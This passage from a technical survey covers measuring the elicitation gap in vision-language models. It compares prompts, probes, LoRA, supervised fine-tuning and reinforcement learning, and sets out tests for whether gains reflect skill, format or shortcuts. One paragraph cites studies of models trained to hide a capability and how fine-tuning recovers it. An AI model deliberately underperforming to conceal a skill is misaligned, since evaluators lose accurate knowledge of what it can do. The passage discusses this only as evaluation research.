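The rule in the other set, HOI, concerns what a person is doing with an object, such as jumping on a motorcycle. Vompa and colleagues report that soft prompts worked poorly here, while LoRA raised Phi-3.5 from 52.1% to 77.4% and Gemma 3 4B from 56.5% to 84.2%. They conclude that a learned prompt is enough for simple concepts, but reasoning about relations requires changing the weights. With only one dataset of each kind, something else about the puzzles could explain the difference.

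The contrast with *Hidden in plain sight* may come from the size of the soft prompts. Vompa and colleagues placed 100 learned vectors after the images, and in one version another 100 before the prompt, while Fu and colleagues used at most ten and saw little benefit beyond five. That suggests size isn't the whole explanation, but Fu and colleagues didn't test anything close to 100. The models and tasks also differed. An evaluator who finds that a short soft prompt fails should try a longer one before concluding that the weights have to change.

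*Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) describes a classifier that bypasses a VLM's written answer. It reads 20 of the model's attention heads, fewer than 5% of the total, and takes a majority vote. It needs only a few labelled examples and beat LoRA fine-tuning. A user who types a question into the model would not get this benefit.

### When the visual features are the limit

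The encoder's features are sometimes too weak for the task. In Fu and colleagues' tests, SigLIP's readout scored 24.8% on matching parts with the same function, no better than guessing. They also found that InternVL could not make up for its encoder when the readout did badly.

Vompa and colleagues trained models to separate the two groups of images more clearly as well as to answer correctly. After this training, the models' answers were about as accurate as a readout from the final layer. On the HOI puzzles, for example, Phi-3.5's answers were 78.9% accurate and the readout 79.4%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the visual features had become the limit on accuracy. Training the encoder along with the language model brought no significant improvement, so they suspect that the remaining problem lies in the model's design.

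A large gap between readout and answer is less common than the term "linear reasoning bottleneck" suggests. Vompa and colleagues use the term whenever a model's answers fail to beat the readout, even when the two are statistically tied. In 84 of their 128 comparisons, the answers were not significantly worse than the readout. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answers scored up to 93.6% on OpenWorld without extra training, compared with 86.8% for its readout.

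Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that a language model can make up for weaker visual features. This makes it harder to trace a failure to one component, because a stronger language model may hide a weak visual encoder.

For spatial questions, such as whether one object is above or to the left of another, Chandhok and colleagues instead conclude that VLMs need better encoders. Their encoder and projector probes did badly on these questions, and the VLMs' answers were right more often. But the language model can learn about the image only through the encoder, so if its answers really depend on the image, the encoder must have passed on more than the probe could find. The probe averaged the vectors from all parts of the image, which can blur the spatial information these questions need.

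A readout can score far below the model's own answers. On the OpenWorld puzzles, the readout from Gemma 3 27B's final layer scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, while the model answered 93.2% correctly.

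## What fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training data adds

A probe can show that a VLM's vectors contain an answer, but the model may still write a different one. Fine-tuning tests whether labelled examples of the task can change what the model writes. Scores usually rise, by a few points to more than 40, though some models score lower after fine-tuning. Measuring the fine-tuning gap requires both trying different prompts on a model and fine-tuning that same model, which researchers seldom do.

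### How to fine-tune a model for an evaluation

The evaluator first needs training data that doesn't overlap with the test set. *ChitraMiti* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems in Bengali, has a training split of 11,231 items. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) had only a validation split besides the test set in *VLM-SubtleBench*, so they trained on it and had no separate data for choosing settings.

Different questions can also share a picture. VLM-SubtleBench asks several questions about the same pair of video frames when the camera moves in more than one direction. If the evaluator splits the data by question, one of these could end up in the training set and another in the test set. Splitting by video prevents this, but Kim and colleagues don't say which method they used.

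Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, which training makes as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log pθ(y(i) | x(i))

N is the number of examples, x(i) is the image and prompt of example i, y(i) is its correct answer, and pθ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer. If the answer is the letter C, the example adds 1.39 to the sum when the model gives C a probability of 25%, and 0.11 when it gives C a probability of 90%. The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum over its tokens, so if the examples include written reasoning, most of the loss may come from the reasoning.

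Training on examples in the test's format also teaches the model that format. A model that used to write "balance" instead of "C" may learn to write the letter, and its score will rise even if it understands the image no better. Reporting coverage before and after training would show how much of the gain could come from learning the format.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead adds to each chosen weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

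W' = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which trains VLMs to judge how far along a task is, applied LoRA at rank 8 to all linear layers, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and two passes through the data. Kim and colleagues trained all the weights for three passes, with a learning rate of 0.00001. *ChitraMiti* used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the fixed weights in fewer bits.

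Training more parts of the model doesn't always help. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how VLMs read diagrams, training the language model alone raised accuracy on every feature tested. Also training the vision encoder helped mainly with features whose signals were weak in the original encoder, and did not help with the colour or number of nodes. *Hidden in plain sight* also found that the language model was usually the most useful part to train.

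The evaluator also has to decide when to stop training, because a model that sees the same examples too often may memorize them. The evaluator can check accuracy on validation data during training and keep the best version. Kim and colleagues instead set the number of passes at three in advance, which came to about 120 updates of 32 examples each. That number may not suit the model, but they didn't choose it by looking at the test score. After training, the evaluator scores the model on the untouched test questions, and preferably on some unrelated benchmarks to see whether training has damaged other abilities.

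### Subtle differences between two images

VLM-SubtleBench has about 13,000 questions on pairs of similar images, including photographs, chest X-rays and computer-drawn shapes. They cover ten kinds of difference, such as which image has more people or which frame came first. Chance level is 43.3%, and people scored 95.5% on a sample of 1,000 questions. Kim and colleagues tried seven prompting strategies on OpenAI's GPT-5-main:

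| Strategy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline, answering with only a letter | 71.3% |
| Writing out reasoning before the answer | 73.1% |
| Adding copies with boxes around the largest changes | 71.5% |
| Adding an image of the pixel differences | 71.2% |
| Describing the differences, then answering in a second step | 71.0% |
| Drawing a grid on both images | 70.6% |
| Adding a blend of the two images | 70.2% |
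| Joining the two images into one | 68.2% |

Five of the seven strategies change the images, so they also test how the images are presented. The other two ask for reasoning or a description and leave the images unchanged. The two-step strategy failed partly because the model often wrote in the first step that there was no difference, then answered wrongly in the second.

Kim and colleagues write that reasoning helped in nine of the ten categories, but their table shows gains in eight. Scores fell from 92.7% to 91.2% on emotion and from 57.5% to 57.0% on viewpoint. Even with the best strategy for each category, GPT-5-main would average only 74.7%, and that figure overstates the benefit of prompting because it uses the test scores to choose the strategies.

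Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 59.4% to 69.5% after training on the validation split's 1,277 questions. On the scale from chance to human level,

Before: (59.4 − 43.3)/(95.5 − 43.3) = 31%

After: (69.5 − 43.3)/(95.5 − 43.3) = 50%

With about 11,700 test questions, the standard error of each score is below half a point, so sampling error can't explain the gain. The gains were very uneven across categories. The last column here divides each gain by the distance that remained to human accuracy:

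| Kind of difference | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of remaining distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | 58.0% | 77.0% | 19.0 | 49% |
| Attribute, such as colour or size | 46.5% | 62.0% | 15.5 | 34% |
| Image quality | 70.9% | 85.9% | 15.0 | 53% |
| Existence of an object | 73.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 | 50% |
| Viewpoint | 47.5% | 57.5% | 10.0 | 20% |
| Spatial position | 39.5% | 47.0% | 7.5 | 14% |
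| Action | 69.3% | 75.4% | 6.1 | 21% |
| State, such as peeled or cracked | 63.7% | 69.1% | 5.4 | 18% |
| Emotion | 87.8% | 92.2% | 4.4 | 85% |
| Temporal order | 50.2% | 52.5% | 2.3 | 5% |

The small gain on emotion brought the model almost to human level, while the gain on temporal order may be noise. With 1,009 temporal questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so 52.5% is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues suggest that progress on spatial and temporal questions may need richer reasoning rather than more training on the same kind of data. The experiment can't settle this because the model trained on only about 110 temporal examples, assuming the validation split has the same mix of questions as the test split.

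The largest gains also came in categories with many computer-drawn images. Nearly half of the attribute questions and over a third of the quantity questions use images of simple shapes. Kim and colleagues don't break down the trained model's scores by image source, so it's unclear how much of the improvement on these questions applies to photographs.

A bigger problem for measuring the fine-tuning gap is that they tested the prompts on GPT-5-main but trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the Qwen model, they measured S(M', p0) − S(M, p0), which is 10.1 points, but not S(M, p*). A better prompt might have produced part of that gain without training.

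The closest evidence on whether these prompts would have helped the 7B model comes from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model in the same family, on which the paper tests five of the seven strategies. The paper reports that reasoning slightly improved the larger model's performance, but its figures show gains in three categories and losses in six. When categories are weighted by their number of questions, reasoning lowered the average from 65.4% to 64.3%, and none of the other four strategies raised it. The 7B model might therefore have gained little from these prompts too, although the 72B model is about ten times its size.

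Kim and colleagues then tested whether the training helped on other benchmarks. MMAD is about defects in industrial products, and QAG-360K is about changes between aerial photographs. For comparison, they also trained the model on the same number of questions from MLLM-CompBench, an older benchmark whose image pairs differ more obviously:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on VLM-SubtleBench | Trained on MLLM-CompBench |
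| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMAD | 65.0% | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| QAG-360K | 34.4% | 35.5% | 32.2% |

The training examples were rewritten in each target benchmark's format, so familiarity with the format could explain some of the improvement. But the MLLM-CompBench examples were rewritten in the same way and raised the MMAD score by only 1.3 points, which suggests that format accounts for little of the 4.6-point gain. The 1.1-point gain on QAG-360K amounts to eight more correct answers out of 723 and is smaller than the standard error of 1.8 points.

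### Training a model that starts at chance

The Qwen model already did well on several kinds of subtle difference before training. In Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *VisRes Bench*, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at chance. They hid part of a picture and asked which of four patches filled the hole, sometimes after blurring, rotating or otherwise altering the picture. In other questions they covered 50% or 80% of a street scene and asked which of four complete scenes it matched. The wrong options resembled the right one. The researchers generated 100,000 training images for each type of question:

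| Task | Before | After | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching a scene, 50% covered | 24.9% | 52.2% | 96.1% |
| Filling a hole, rotated picture | 25.5% | 50.8% | 92.0% |
| Filling a hole, unaltered picture | 24.3% | 42.8% | 94.1% |
| Filling a hole, changed brightness | 23.7% | 39.8% | 85.6% |
| Matching a scene, 80% covered | 23.9% | 38.6% | 98.0% |
| Filling a hole, blurred picture | 23.9% | 37.5% | 84.3% |
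| Filling a hole, edges only | 25.1% | 33.2% | 82.6% |

The paper gives averages of 24.5% before training and 43.7% after, a gain of over 19 points. However, the seven scores after training average 42.1%, which makes the gain about 18 points. By the lower figure, the model started at chance and training closed 26% of the gap to human accuracy. The researchers conclude that more data can't fully fix these failures. That is plausible for this model, but they trained only one small VLM, and a larger one might have learned more from the same images.

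The paper doesn't report trying different prompts on the trained 3B model. For six other models, it compares a generic prompt with one that says which visual cues to use. The second prompt raised average scores on these tasks by only about 1 to 4 points, but it helped much more on puzzles in which colours or numbers of objects follow a rule. Gemini 2.5's score on one kind of colour puzzle rose from 27.8% to 67.0%, although a prompt that tells the model to look at colour also gives away part of the solution.

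On the picture-completion tasks, enlarging the images had a larger effect than changing the prompts. Going from 512 to 2,048 pixels on each side raised GPT-5's score from 45.2% to 56.5%. The comparison with its other results is uncertain, because GPT-5 scored only 31.1% on these tasks in the main experiment. Still, an evaluator should probably try larger images before generating 100,000 training examples.

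### Comparing prompts and training on the same model

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, tried both changing how images were presented to Qwen3.5-9B and training the model. Their benchmark contains 1,076 pictures with hidden text, similar to those that Li and colleagues made legible by shrinking them. The model transcribes the text and is scored from 0 to 100 on how closely its answer matches the right one. People scored 98.6.

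The researchers trained the model on 5,905 examples from other sources, including 3,489 synthetic pictures, rather than on a split of the benchmark. They used supervised fine-tuning and their own form of distillation, in which the model learns to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The copy receives the picture, a smaller version of it and the correct text, while the model in training receives only the original picture.

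| Model | Picture given in the test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | Original | 26.5 |
| Untrained | Original and a copy at one eighth of the width and height | 59.0 |
| Untrained | Shrunk to 40×40 pixels | 68.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Original | 72.5 |
| Distillation | Original | 88.6 |
| Distillation | Shrunk to 40×40 pixels | 76.1 |

The model with supervised fine-tuning scored 46 points higher than the untrained model did on the original pictures, but only 4 points higher than the untrained model did on 40×40 pictures. Shrinking the pictures therefore produced most of the gain without training, which Peng and colleagues would have missed if they had tested only the original pictures. The trained model has the practical advantage of working on the original pictures.

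Training also changed which picture size worked best. Distillation raised the score by 7.5 points on 40×40 pictures and by 62.1 points on the originals. The untrained model's best score was 68.6 and the distilled model's was 88.6, a difference of 20 points. Training can also change which prompt works best, so an evaluator who reuses the untrained model's p* after fine-tuning may underestimate what the trained model can do. Searching for a prompt again after training would avoid this, as long as the search uses separate data.

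Both approaches had side effects. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, from 95.9 to 64.7. The scores alone don't show whether the model had become worse at reading documents or had started writing answers in a form the scoring program rejected. Adding a small copy of the image without training left DocVQA almost unchanged but lowered accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, from 86.7% to 52.4%.

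*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) makes a more conventional comparison of prompts and training, using a task in which the model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 Vision scored 83.3%, well above its results with prompts alone, with or without worked examples. The researchers also compared its explanations with human ones, using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The explanations scored 89.2%, but those from the model before fine-tuning, and those written for black images, scored about the same, so this measure can't show whether the explanations became better grounded in the images.

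In *ChitraMiti*, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 12.7% to 34.2% on the benchmark's own test. The gain was about two thirds as large, from 9.6% to 23.6%, on 500 problems from scanned textbook pages, which look quite different from the clean diagrams used in training. The larger Gemma-4-26B scored 35.0% on the textbook problems without this training.

Fine-tuning can also lower a model's scores. *WeThink* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B did significantly worse on every benchmark after supervised fine-tuning on long, repetitive examples of reasoning. The same kind of examples helped the older Qwen2-VL-7B on some benchmarks, including a 5% gain on the maths benchmark DynaMath. With better examples, Qwen2-VL-7B gained 3.5% on average. The weaker model could improve by imitating reasoning that was worse than what the stronger one already produced. If an evaluator had trained only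 Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the lower scores would have reflected the quality of the examples more than the limits of the model.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need worked solutions to imitate. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better answers more probable. In a common method called GRPO, the weight given to answer i depends on how its reward r(i) compares with the others in its group:

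A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes five answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer gets a weight of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all five are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches on four Qwen models, using training questions from the same sources. They also tested DAPO, a version of GRPO that filters out questions on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. These are average scores on four benchmarks of maths with images:

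| Model | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO | DAPO | Supervised, then DAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning did better than GRPO on the three weaker models but worse on the strongest. Yu and colleagues explain that weak models produce too few right answers for GRPO to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning before GRPO makes right answers more common, which would explain why combining the two helped the 2B model most and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly at all.

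The training data differed, though. The supervised models trained on about 50,000 examples with reasoning written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B, while the RL models trained on about 30,000 questions. The smaller models could therefore learn from a stronger model's solutions during supervised training but had to find their own during RL.

The amount of data also affected which method did better. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 examples roughly matched GRPO on 20,000. With 10,000 to 20,000 examples, GRPO continued to improve while supervised fine-tuning levelled off or got slightly worse. Many benchmarks have only a few thousand training examples, so supervised fine-tuning is usually the better first choice for an elicitation test.

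Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Same or Not?*, got the opposite result on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained it to judge whether two pictures show the same household object, using the same 136,000 pairs for both methods. They then tested it on new household objects and on five other kinds of image:

| Test images | Untrained | Supervised | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household objects | 50.1% | 61.2% | 64.0% |
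| Retail products | 43.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Landmarks | 53.9% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Art | 55.5% | 52.3% | 58.7% |
| Birds | 60.7% | 53.9% | 65.0% |
| Animals and plants | 54.4% | 54.2% | 58.7% |
| Mean | 53.0% | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Both methods raised scores on household objects. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on four of the other five kinds of image, although the drop for animals and plants is well within sampling error. RL lowered only the score on landmarks. An evaluator who tested only household objects would have missed these drops and judged the two methods similarly effective.

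The source of the reasoning examples may explain why the two studies disagree. Yu and colleagues used examples written by other Qwen models, while Marsili and colleagues used ones written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yu and colleagues also found that supervised training on reasoning from a different source caused larger losses on other benchmarks. But the two studies also used different tasks, and neither repeated the other's comparison using examples from a different source.

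The hidden-text experiment shows that RL doesn't reliably protect a model's other abilities. DAPO, an RL method, scored about the same on the task as supervised fine-tuning, 73.6 compared with 72.5. It kept most of the original DocVQA score, at 92.3 compared with 64.7 for supervised fine-tuning, but did slightly worse on AI2D. Both methods lowered the score on OCRBench, another reading test, from 879 to below 730.

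Fine-tuning also makes it harder to decide when to stop training. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, the reward on the training questions kept rising, but accuracy on the maths benchmarks levelled off and then fell. An evaluator who trained until the reward stopped rising would have ended up with a worse model than one who used accuracy on validation questions to decide when to stop. Supervised fine-tuning before RL reduced the problem.

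RL can help even when a model starts near chance. *VisuLogic* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 four-option visual puzzles, on which random guessing scored 24.9% and people scored 51.4%. InternVL2.5-38B scored 25.5% when prompted to reason step by step, and 31.1% after RL on 4,296 similar puzzles. That moved it from 2% to 23% of the way from chance to human level. Multiple-choice questions may make this easier, because even a model that guesses is rewarded for about a quarter of its answers. Some of those rewards will reinforce bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck.

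Marsili and colleagues needed more than a few thousand examples to improve their model with RL. The untrained model scored 50.1% on new household objects, compared with 48.5% after RL on 5,000 pairs and 67.3% after RL on all 561,000. If they had stopped at 5,000, they would have found no fine-tuning gap, even though training on the full set raised the score 17 points above the untrained model's.

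## Whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it

Qwen2.5-VL-3B needed far more than 5,000 training pairs before reinforcement learning made it better at recognising household objects, which suggests that it learned something new. If ten pairs had been enough, we would suspect that it already had the skill. But a score can also rise because the model has learned the answer format or a shortcut, meaning a pattern in the dataset that points to the right answer without the skill. For example, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, have the answer "2", so a model that learns to say "2" will score higher without counting any better.

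These four explanations predict different results when an evaluator varies the experiment:

| Source of the gain | Examples needed | Other datasets | With the image removed | Same training on a weaker model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A skill the model already had | Few | Scores rise | No gain | Little gain if that model lacks the skill |
| A newly learned skill | Many | Scores rise on similar tasks | No gain | Slower gain |
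| The answer format | Few | Scores rise if the format is the same | A rise to about chance level | Similar gain |
| A shortcut | Few or many | The gain shrinks or vanishes | The gain remains | Similar gain |

Several of these can contribute to one gain, so a test may only show how much of it each explains.

### How many examples the gain needs

If a model already has a skill, a few examples should be enough to show it what the task is. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. They record the model's loss on each training label just before it trains on that label, then subtract the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

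EDL = Σ ℓ(i) − n × L(test)

EDL is the excess description length, ℓ(i) is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples, and L(test) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, and guessing evenly among four options gives a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose two models start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits, and finish training on 1,000 examples with a loss of 0.5 bits. The first stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.5, so its EDL is 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 15 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so its average loss during training is 1.25 bits and its EDL is 1,000 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 750 bits. Both models have the same loss before and after training, but the second took in 50 times as much information.

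Ten labels can be enough because an example also helps identify the task. If any of eight rules could apply, an example that fits only one of them identifies the right one. Experiments on models trained to hide a skill, including those in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) and *The Elicitation Game*, show that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations usually recovers the skill, while weak demonstrations recover only part of it.

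Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows if the model already has the skill, but it may rise at first if the model has to learn the skill. This is because the model has to encounter several components of the task before it can use any of them well. They report both patterns in text models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, so EDL doesn't simply reflect the amount of training.

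When the format is new to the model, a small EDL is weaker evidence that the model already had the skill, since models also learn formats quickly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer. This doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut that also works on the test questions lowers the loss just as a skill would. A large EDL can also mislead, since a badly chosen learning rate can slow fine-tuning even when the model already has the skill.

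### Whether the gain carries over to other datasets

A skill should help with other datasets that require it. *ViCrit* (2025) inserted false details into image captions and used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, to find them. Both models improved on ten other benchmarks. A shortcut in the captions could hardly have helped with all ten. But the result doesn't show whether training taught the models to look more closely or got them to use visual details they had ignored, because either change would carry over to other benchmarks.

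Transfer can also come from a shared answer format, so it helps to train a second copy of the model on a different dataset in the same format, as Kim and colleagues did for VLM-SubtleBench. Another control is to train on wrong labels. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) fine-tuned a text model on Amazon reviews, once with correct labels and once with deliberately wrong ones. On IMDB film reviews, the two versions scored 48.65% and 48.80%. Film reviews are normally either positive or negative, so guessing gets about half of them right. These scores therefore show much less than a large improvement in both versions would have, which would have ruled out the correct labels as the reason.

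When a gain from fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new dataset, the model may have learned a shortcut, it may have learned a real but narrow skill, or the training may have damaged another ability that the new dataset requires.

### Training on the format alone

The easiest way to check whether a gain comes from format is to score the replies from before and after training with the same answer extractor, one that accepts any clear answer. This needs no extra training. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) did this for text models after reinforcement learning. On three multiple-choice benchmarks unrelated to the training, the average gain was 22.5 points with the usual extractors but 4.0 points when the same replies were scored with one fixed extractor, so 82% of the reported gain came from where the models wrote their answers. The share was too unstable to estimate on the study's other benchmarks.

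A stricter test trains a copy of the model only on format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared a method that rewards a text model for being confident in its answers with a control that rewards it only for following the required format. The confidence method generally did better, but on some benchmarks the format reward matched or slightly beat it. On those benchmarks, learning the format could explain the method's gains without any improvement in reasoning.

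The control can also make format look more important than it is. If the format includes space for intermediate steps, a model that learns to use it may start reasoning through questions it used to answer directly. The evaluator would then attribute the gain to format, even though the model would also be reasoning better.

### Removing the image

Text alone should not be enough to answer a visual question. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench, then tested it with and without the video. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) did the same with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it on Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a dataset of short clips whose answer options are similar actions, such as moving an object left or right. They also tested it on Perception Test, whose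 videos and questions are quite different from those in SSv2.

| Model and test | With video, before and after | Without video, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, VSI-Bench | 36.7 / 57.1 | 25.9 / 44.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, VSI-Bench with predictable questions removed | 31.3 / 48.7 | 20.3 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SSv2 | 49.1 / 89.6 | 19.3 / 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Perception Test | 61.1 / 61.1 | 21.3 / 38.3 |

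Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Video's score on VSI-Bench by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it. Better use of the video may account for more than the 1.6-point difference, because a model that can answer a question from the text alone may still answer it from the video when it has both.

Shin and colleagues' results show that the subtraction can greatly understate the gain from video. They recorded the directions of the model's internal vectors when it read only text, then trained the model again while removing any part of the weight update that acted on those directions. Across seven video models, this version gained nearly as much accuracy on SSv2 as ordinary fine-tuning, and its text-only accuracy rose far less. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the shortcut. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, subtraction would have attributed only 10 of the 40.5 points to the video.

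The Perception Test result looks worse for ordinary fine-tuning, because accuracy with the video didn't improve while text-only accuracy rose by 17 points. But some of that rise probably occurred because Shin and colleagues had removed the questions that the untrained model consistently answered correctly without the video, which pushed its text-only score below chance. Perception Test questions have three options, so a model that merely guessed differently would rise from 21.3% to about 33%. The shortcut may account for only about 5 of the 17 points.

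Removing questions that models can answer from text alone doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut either. Shin and colleagues filtered their training data this way, yet text-only accuracy on SSv2 was already far above chance after training on 1,000 examples, the smallest number they tried. So a gain from a small training set isn't enough to show that the model already had the skill.

An evaluator can also remove the image during training. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of a benchmark's test questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had a score. The model gained 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, another template-based visual benchmark. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. The model's score fell by 0.7 points on MMMU, which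 covers university subjects. GPT-4o still answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, presumably from knowledge it already had. A model can therefore answer questions without the image by using general knowledge as well as the dataset's regularities.

### Hiding only the relevant part of the image

Removing the whole image is a drastic change, so some researchers hide only what the question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the relevant region and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed:

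VSI = Σ p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a))

VSI is the Visual Sensitivity Index, p(a) is the probability of token a with the original image, and q(a) is its probability with the blurred one. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. If blurring the image lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 88%, the VSI is about 0.03, so a sample can count as insensitive even when blurring has a small effect.

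On three benchmarks, six VLMs were insensitive on 40% to 97% of the samples. The share was typically highest on HallusionBench, which has many charts and diagrams in which the relevant region is hard to find. When Zhang blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of 200 samples were insensitive, compared with 41.5% when only the region was blurred. The model was clearly using the images, but often not the part the question was about. It may have relied on context, for example by guessing that there is a spoon because the picture shows a kitchen.

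Zhang also trained probes on the models' vision encoders, using 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. The probes distinguished blurred images from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, though the models' most likely next token changed on only 2% to 11% of these samples. The encoders therefore captured information about the blur, but they may not have captured the detail needed to answer the question, since a probe can detect blur without recognising the object.

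If a fine-tuned model's answers don't change when the relevant region is blurred, the training did not necessarily teach it a shortcut. Zhang found the same behaviour in released models without any extra training on the benchmark, so an evaluator has to run the test before fine-tuning as well. Answers that don't change under blurring are also often right. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMVP, a test of basic visual differences, the error rate was 15% for the least sensitive fifth of the samples and 25% for the most sensitive fifth. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that accuracy can stay high on answers that don't change when the relevant detail is degraded.

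That paper also uses pairs of images in which an edit changes the right answer while the question stays the same. These pairs are a better test of fine-tuning, because a model that relies only on the text must give the same answer to both. If the trained model gets more pairs entirely right than the untrained one, its gain can't come from the text alone.

### Giving a weaker model the same training

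*How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well text models write instructions for everyday procedures, applied the same fine-tuning to checkpoints from different stages of a model's original training. If the gains came mainly from learning the format, early checkpoints should have gained about as much as later ones, because a format should be about as easy to teach to a weak model as to a strong one. The paper also trained models on only some topics, since a gain from format should spread to all of them. It concludes that format can't explain its gains.

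In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried a much more extreme version. They made 5,000 copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and added random noise to the language model's weights in each, without ever calculating how to improve the weights. They tested the copies on a small set of training questions, kept the best 50, and combined their answers to new questions by vote. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations in photographs, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 69.0%.

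The noise was unrelated to the task, so the training questions could affect the result only by determining which 50 copies were kept. There are about 2 to the power of 400 ways to choose 50 copies from 5,000, so the selection can have carried at most about 400 bits of information about the task, which is very little for teaching a visual skill. When Gan and Isola used the method on untrained text models, scores on an arithmetic puzzle stayed near zero at every model size. Pretrained models improved, except for the very smallest. This suggests that pretraining had brought the weights close to ones that could do the task.

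Voting may explain part of the gain on GQA, because Gan and Isola compared 50 votes with a single answer from the original model, and voting also helped models they trained in other ways. Formatting may explain another part. They didn't measure its effect separately on GQA, but they did for a text model on school maths problems, where 19.0% of all answers became correct only because their format was fixed, and 12.3% because the model now solved the problem.

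An untrained or weaker model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because it lacks the general features that would let it learn the skill quickly. In the second case, fine-tuning could still have taught the stronger model something new.

### Limiting which weights may change

If changing very few of a model's parameters is enough to produce the gain, fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught a new skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of text models recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The gain could still come from learning the answer format, which may also need only a handful of parameters.

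Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, use a different restriction. Their method, mask fine-tuning, leaves every weight of the original model fixed and learns a mask M that multiplies the weights W one by one:

W' = W ⊙ M

In the soft version, each number in the mask lies between 0 and 1, so a weight can shrink but can't grow or change sign. In the hard version, each number is either 0 or 1, so training only decides which weights to switch off. These are some results for a VLM built on the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B:

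| | GQA | POPE | ScienceQA | MMMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5.7 | 49.9 | 3.2 | 22.6 |
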